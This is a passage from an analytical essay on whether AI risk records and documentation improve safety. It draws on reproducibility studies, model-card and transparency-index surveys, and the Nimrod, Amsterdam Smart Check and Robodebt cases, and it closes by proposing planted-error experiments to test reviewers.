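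Raff also sent questions about 50 papers to their authors. Reproduction succeeded in 22 of the 26 cases where an author replied, and in one of the 24 where nobody did. Authors apparently still had the information missing from their papers, and a reader who couldn't reach them had almost no chance of reproducing the work. But authors who answer email may also write clearer papers, and Raff suggests that a reply may have encouraged more effort. One person also made all the attempts.

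*Position* (2026), a paper on verifying machine learning research, summarises this result as reproducibility rising to 85% when the authors help. This is easy to misread, because only 23 (46%) of the 50 papers whose authors Raff contacted were reproducible, compared with 68% of the rest. The contacted group presumably did worse because Raff wrote mostly when stuck.

The papers dated from 1984 to 2017, and their age had no detectable effect on success. Written information seems to remain usable over time. Any information that readers lacked in 2015 was probably missing from the paper when it was published, so the time to record something is while the work is going on.

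In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2024) selected 30 highly cited studies from 2012, 2014 and 2016 to reproduce, deliberately without contacting the original authors. They dropped eight because the data or hardware was unavailable to them, and spent at most 40 hours on each of the other 22. They reproduced at least part of 11 studies: six of the seven with both code and data available (86%) and five of the 15 with only data available (33%). The samples are small, and the 95% intervals, roughly 49% to 97% and 15% to 58%, overlap. More than half of the unsuccessful attempts reached the time limit.

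The study's most useful finding for anyone designing a risk record is that poor documentation of data was associated with failure, while poor documentation of code made little difference as long as the code was available. The two problems most strongly associated with failure were a dataset that didn't match the version online and a missing explanation of how the researchers had divided the data into training and test sets. A developer with little time should therefore save the code as it is and use that time to describe the data.

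Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, used language models to check 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences. The share of experimental papers that shared both code and data rose from 11% in 2014 to 64% in 2024. They estimate that the share of reproducible papers rose from 28% to 64% over the same period. But they got this estimate by applying Gundersen and colleagues' reproducibility rates of 33% and 86% to the newer papers, without rerunning any experiments, so it depends on 22 studies from 2016 or earlier.

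Saved files can also stop working. Collberg and Proebsting tried to run the code from 601 computer science papers and succeeded for only 48.3% of them, according to Coakley and colleagues.

A published paper is a harsh test because companies can also consult job histories, old messages and colleagues. But colleagues leave, and automatic records mostly preserve what a system did. Uber's excellent logs could not show why anyone had accepted the risk, and one supplier in the pilot audits had already lost access to some of its development data. The recitals of the EU's Code of Practice, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, conclude that companies cannot wait until after a serious incident to start collecting the relevant information. The recitals argue for this without giving data, but the reproduction studies also suggest it. This is the best supported of the four premises, especially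 for reasons and choices.

### What developers write down

Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications*, examined 85 projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The choice of projects favoured careful developers, since they used software libraries for purposes such as measuring fairness or protecting privacy. From 2,937 lines of code that write something to a log, the researchers drew a sample of 340 and sorted them by content:

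| What the line of code logged | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No metric, mostly debugging messages | 249 | 73.2% |
| Training settings | 48 | 14.1% |
| Performance, such as accuracy | 17 | 5.0% |
| Model weights | 15 | 4.4% |
| Unclear | 11 | 3.2% |

No category covered fairness, privacy or explainability. Yet 14 of the projects used fairness functions, so some developers were apparently measuring fairness without logging the results. They may have saved the results in a notebook or a report, which the study would not have detected. Foalem and colleagues also emailed 2,735 contributors and got 22 replies. One replied that their logging supported responsible AI "In no way, because the top-down commitment is missing." The response rate was 0.8%, so the survey shows that some contributors hold such views but reveals little about how common they are.

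Public documentation has similar gaps. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) analysed 32,111 model cards posted by October 2022 on Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models. About 43% of the models there had a card, though those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads.

| Section of the card | Filled in, all cards | Filled in, top 100 cards |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
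| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers described how they built a model far more often than how well it worked or where it would fail. The data are four years old, and the researchers will have missed some sections because they searched for them by keyword. But even among the top model cards, more than half had no evaluation section.

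*Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) covers fewer documents in more depth, checking 132 of them, including 28 model cards from companies, against 22 questions. For 18 of the questions, fewer than half the documents had an answer. About 35% discussed bias or ethics, but fewer than 10% gave any measurements or explained how the developers had dealt with the problem. One company simply wrote in its card that it had tried to avoid bias by leaving out demographic data.

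Large companies' public disclosures aren't much better. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 developers of large general-purpose models on 100 indicators of what they disclose in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*. The average score was about 41, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, xAI and Midjourney share no information about their models' risks or what they do to reduce them.

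Part of the fall since 2024 comes from changes to the index itself. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the team made the criteria for several indicators stricter, and it also scored some companies for the first time. But some companies became less open. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed how much computing power and energy it had used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

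For risk records, Wan and colleagues' findings on evaluations matter more than the average score. Companies usually publish some results from risk tests, but often too little about the method for an outsider to repeat the tests. None of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests, so readers can't judge how much this overlap inflated the results. Companies may still keep all of this information privately, so the index, which measures what they publish, is only weak evidence of what they record.

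Readers can also learn almost nothing about truthfulness from these counts, because a section counts as filled in whether or not it is correct. The reproduction studies provide a little evidence. Raff rarely suspected that a paper's results were false. Gundersen and colleagues found five cases in which the dataset online didn't match the one described, and one in which the published settings weren't those the researchers had used. Omissions and honest mistakes therefore seem to be bigger problems than lying, at least among academics, who don't have a product launch at stake.

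So developers generally do not keep full records voluntarily. The premise can still be true of developers who are required to keep records, if the requirement can overcome their reasons for not doing so.

### Cost, secrecy, lawsuits and box-ticking

The usual excuse for not keeping such records is that they take too long. In an experiment by Liang and colleagues, a detailed model card of about 600 words took 40 minutes to write. That is quick, but a Hugging Face employee wrote the cards about other people's models and so had no decisions to justify. The 34 documents of the York method take far longer. Under the EU Code, the detail in a company's documentation should be proportionate to the risk, with simpler arrangements for small firms. That seems right, since a model that recommends songs doesn't need a safety case, and a few days of writing are a small part of the budget for a model that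 drives a van. Leaving things out also takes up time later, when someone tries to reproduce the work. One of Raff's reproductions took four and a half years, on and off.

Trade secrets are a good reason not to publish a record, but a company can still keep one and show it in full only to people who have a duty of confidentiality. Under the Code, EU confidentiality rules still apply to whatever companies send to the AI Office. The high scores of IBM and other firms that sell mainly to businesses also suggest that more openness is commercially possible, perhaps because business customers ask for it. The trade-secret objection is stronger where a record describes a method that a rival could copy.

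The fear of lawsuits is harder to answer. If an engineer writes that the hospital's software will contribute to 3 deaths a year, and a manager signs to accept this, a claimant's lawyer will want to read both statements to the court. A vague record such as "Night performance tested, risk acceptable" would help the lawyer much less. Companies therefore have a reason to prefer vague records, and their own lawyers may advise them to keep records that way.

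The Code's recitals state that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. This gives companies little reassurance about recording risk estimates before launch, because the Code is voluntary and the statement covers only incident reports. A better reassurance is that a record made before launch protects a company from being judged in hindsight, though this helps only companies whose reasoning was sound.

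Lawmakers could also offer some legal protection for candid records. American pilots who promptly report their own accidental violations to a confidential system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty, which gives them a reason to be honest. Extending this protection to risk records would deprive injured people of evidence they might need. A narrow rule that stops regulators from punishing a company merely for having written down a risk would probably do victims little harm.

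That leaves box-ticking, where people complete the form and nothing else changes. Coakley and colleagues looked at what happened after the conferences introduced reproducibility checklists, starting with NeurIPS in 2019. The table shows how fast the share of papers with each kind of information was changing at all five conferences, in percentage points a year:

| Information in the paper | 2014–2018 | 2019–2024 |
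|---|---|---|
| Code | +4.24 | +5.76 |
| Public dataset | +3.48 | +1.26 |
| Division into training and test data | +2.19 | +0.41 |
| Hardware used | +0.51 | +7.58 |
| Software versions | −0.38 | +1.10 |
| Experimental settings | +1.19 | +1.26 |

Code sharing was already rising quickly before any of the checklists appeared. The biggest change afterwards was in naming the hardware, which takes one line. Progress on describing how the data were split, which a reader needs to know to check for leakage, nearly stopped. This pattern looks a lot like box-ticking, but at NeurIPS the harder items improved as well. Descriptions of data splits had been rising by 0.28 points a year and then rose by 2.1 a year, while descriptions of experimental settings had been falling by 0.8 points a year and then rose by 3.06. Authors can choose where to submit, and each trend rests on only a few years of data, so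 the checklists' effect could be better or worse than these figures suggest.

Liang and colleagues found that model-building software had apparently written 85% of the environmental impact sections. This is fine, because a computer can log energy use more reliably than a person can. But having software fill in the reasons for accepting a risk would defeat the purpose of recording them.

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) warns that companies might game its scores and could use transparency to deflect further scrutiny. Companies are likely to answer yes to a question such as "Have you considered fairness?", so the best protection is probably to ask for things that are tedious to fake and easy to check, such as raw counts and dated test outputs.

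### What reviewers can find

Data leakage is a good test of whether reviewers can find faults from records, because it is common and the people who cause it usually don't know about it. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in Machine-Learning-Based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) collects reports of leakage affecting roughly 300 papers in 17 fields. Other researchers had found these errors, which shows that reviewers can catch them.

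Kapoor and Narayanan re-examined research on predicting civil wars, where several papers had reported that complex machine learning models far outperformed older statistical methods. All of these results depended on leakage. In one case, the researchers had filled in missing values using the training and test data together, so information from the test data reached the model. Once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did not perform meaningfully better than the older methods. Nobody could have found the errors from the papers alone, without the code and data. Kapoor and Narayanan proposed a form on which researchers must argue, point by point, that their work has no leakage, and they think it would have exposed every error in these papers.

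*Machine learning models for identifying prediabetes*, a September 2026 review by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, shows how much reviewers can learn from reading alone. The team assessed 26 studies of models for blood sugar problems that precede diabetes. For each study they asked, among other things, whether the training and test data were properly separate, whether the researchers had chosen predictors using only the training data, and whether they had tuned the model on the data they later used to evaluate it.

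Some faults were visible. Three studies had used a blood sugar measurement both to define prediabetes and to predict it, which makes the prediction circular, and four others may have done the same. In at least one study, the researchers had chosen some predictors before splitting the data. Overall, Wang and colleagues judged 12 of the 26 studies to be at high risk of bias.

The reviewers marked a step "unclear" when a paper didn't explain it, and they concluded that they could not rule out inflated results from leakage across the evidence as a whole. They also couldn't calculate how much the overlapping blood sugar measurements had inflated the results, because most studies had not reported the same model with and without them. Some papers didn't explain whether researchers had filled in missing data before or after dividing the dataset. A sentence from the original researchers would have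 settled most of these questions.

The review also gives a rough idea of how much the visible faults mattered. The studies mostly reported performance as AUC, the chance that a model scores a random person with the condition above a random person without it, so guessing gives 0.5. Leaving out all 12 high-risk studies lowered the median AUC only from 0.820 to 0.800. In the one study that tested its model on people from independent groups, the AUC fell much further, from 0.746 to 0.590 in one group and to 0.523, barely better than guessing, in the other. Readers could not have learned of this drop until someone ran the test, though the result comes from a single model, which worked from images of the retina, and may not be typical.

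Reviewers can find faults from records, but mostly only those that the records are detailed enough to expose. METR's reviewers could tell that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it looked because the internal report included unflattering examples. For other faults, reviewers mainly use the record to decide which tests to run.

### Files written to show that a system is safe

In a 2011 paper on safety cases, Nancy Leveson, the engineer behind systems-theoretic process analysis, argued that people who set out to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and explain away contrary evidence. A longer file can worsen this confirmation bias by making a wrong conclusion look better supported. Reviewers who start from the file may develop the same bias.

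The standard example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. One caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Only a few years earlier, the manufacturer, BAE Systems, had compiled a safety case for the plane to find such dangers. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review of 2009 called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". The people involved had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more than thirty years, and they treated the exercise as paperwork. BAE Systems handed over the work with about 40% of the hazards still open and another 30% unclassified, and did not make this clear to its customer. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, also failed to do its job properly.

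This is strong evidence that a thick file does not make a system safe, but weaker evidence against keeping records. The open hazards were in the documents, so a reviewer who counted them would have known the work was unfinished. Haddon-Cave could also establish what had gone wrong and who was responsible largely because the documents existed. He recommended shorter, more practical safety cases and did not propose abolishing them.

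Leveson recommends having people look for ways the system could be unsafe. A risk record suits this better than a safety case, because its writers don't have to argue that the system is safe. The company could also pay someone to write the best case against launch and put it in the same file. Planting a few false numbers, as Murray and colleagues did with their cybersecurity expert, would show whether reviewers were reading critically. None of these measures will work if the people in charge have already decided that the system is safe, as they had with the Nimrod.

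### When findings change decisions

Amsterdam dropped a model for screening welfare applications because of what it found in a pilot. According to a 2025 investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw, the city built the model, called Smart Check, to pick out applications to examine more closely for fraud or error. Early tests showed that it wrongly flagged too many applicants with a migrant background. The developers reweighted the training data, and the bias in the tests shrank. But when the city piloted the model on real applications in 2023, it showed a new bias against Dutch nationals and women, and it did not clearly outperform the city's caseworkers.

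The city could see the reversal because it had measured errors by group before and during the pilot. But Amsterdam was unusually receptive to such findings, because Dutch politicians were still dealing with the childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, and wanted to avoid another. A private company with a launch date to meet might have gone ahead despite the same results.

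Energy projects offer a similar case from outside machine learning. Menke, Elsheikh and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning cannot decarbonise the subsurface until it can be audited*, describe a carbon dioxide storage site at In Salah in Algeria, where operators suspended injection in June 2011 after an analysis of data from the site. At Pohang in South Korea, a geothermal project was suspended only after its fluid injection triggered a magnitude 5.5 earthquake in 2017.

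Written warnings can also have no effect. Australia's Robodebt scheme, a simple automated system without machine learning, calculated welfare debts by spreading a person's annual income evenly over the year. In 2014, before the scheme began, government lawyers advised in writing that this approach did not fit the law. The proposal that went to the cabinet left out the warning, and the scheme went ahead. The government pursued hundreds of thousands of people before conceding in court in 2019 that such a debt was unlawful. When a royal commission reported in 2023, it could trace who had received the advice. The record helped to establish blame, but it had not prevented people from paying debts they didn't owe.

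These cases probably differ in whether the finding reached somebody who had both the power to stop the project and a reason to use it. The lawyers' advice was clear, but it didn't reach the ministers who were deciding. Menke and colleagues propose a checklist for machine learning in such projects that includes documenting how the model's output leads to somebody's action. The same idea would help with risk records. Suppose the hospital writes down in advance that it will switch off the software if radiologists miss more than half of the tumours the software misses. Someone who finds that they do can then point to the agreed consequence, and a manager who still chooses to ignore it has to do so openly.

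Outside reviewers also need some power. American bank supervisors gave up part of theirs in April 2026, when they stopped criticising banks for departing from the guidance on models.

There is also some evidence that documentation can be unhelpful, by leading more people to use models whose faults haven't been fixed. Liang and colleagues added detailed cards to 42 popular models on Hugging Face that had little or no documentation, and compared their weekly downloads with those of 92 similar models. Downloads of the 42 rose moderately. The cards didn't change the models, so if the cards caused the increase, more people were using models with the same faults as before. Those users may have been better informed about the limitations, but the experiment didn't measure that.

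### What developers notice while writing

Records might make systems safer even if no reviewer reads them, because writing down an assumption can make a developer doubt it. Explaining a plan to a colleague often has the same effect, but the effect on safety is hard to measure.

*Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* describes a small controlled experiment with DocML, an add-on the researchers built for the notebooks in which data scientists write code. DocML shows the sections of a model card next to the code, explains what belongs in each, links the text to the relevant code, and warns the user about empty sections. The researchers randomly gave the tool to half of the 16 participants, all of whom had learned about model cards beforehand. Each participant got a notebook with a poor model card and had about 20 minutes for each of two tasks. The first was to choose a model and complete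 its documentation, and the second was to build a new model and update the card.

Three of the eight people with the tool added something about ethics, such as the model's use of race as a predictor, and nobody in the other group did. This is suggestive at best, because if the tool made no difference, there would be a 10% chance that all three people landed in the group that had it. The tool also displayed a heading about fairness, so it is unsurprising that some people wrote something under it.

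The researchers had planted three errors in the card that contradicted the code, without telling the participants. The group with the tool corrected nine of a possible 24, and the group without it corrected ten. DocML seems to have changed which topics people wrote about without making them better at noticing errors. It did help people keep the card consistent with the notebook's own notes. Six of the eight people with the tool did so, compared with two of the eight without it.

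People learning a new tool in a one-hour session may not get much out of it, and the researchers note that they could not observe long-term effects. The result is still a useful warning that people prompted to write about ethics will do so without necessarily finding a wrong number, which takes a different kind of attention.

### Accidents

None of the studies above links risk records to fewer accidents. They measure whether documents exist, whether outsiders can repeat a result, and whether reviewers or developers spot errors. The Nimrod and Robodebt inquiries examined real harm, but each covers one case, and neither shows how often good records have prevented harm.

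Incident counts don't show whether keeping risk records makes AI systems safer. According to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026), the AI Incident Database recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, a 55% rise during a period when far more people were using AI and more of them were reporting problems. The totals also don't separate incidents involving developers who kept good risk records from those involving developers who kept none.

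It would be difficult to test whether good records make systems safer. Suppose they would halve a delivery van's night collisions from 0.1 to 0.05 a year. For an 80% chance of detecting this at the 5% significance level, researchers would need about 470 van-years with good records and 470 without. A large fleet could reach that in a year, but a fleet usually shares one set of records, so researchers would have to compare many companies. The companies that keep good records are probably more careful in other ways too. Nor could a study that counts accidents measure whether records prevent catastrophes that have never happened.

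Planting errors is more practical. In the DocML experiment, people without the tool corrected 42% of the planted errors. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement to 62%, researchers would need a little over 30 people in each group, assuming that spotting one error doesn't affect the chance of spotting the next. The same design would work for reviewers. Half could get a full risk record and half a model card for the same flawed system, and researchers could count the flaws each group found and the reviewers who recommended against launch. This would test whether records help people find faults and act on them, and a large developer could run it in a few weeks.
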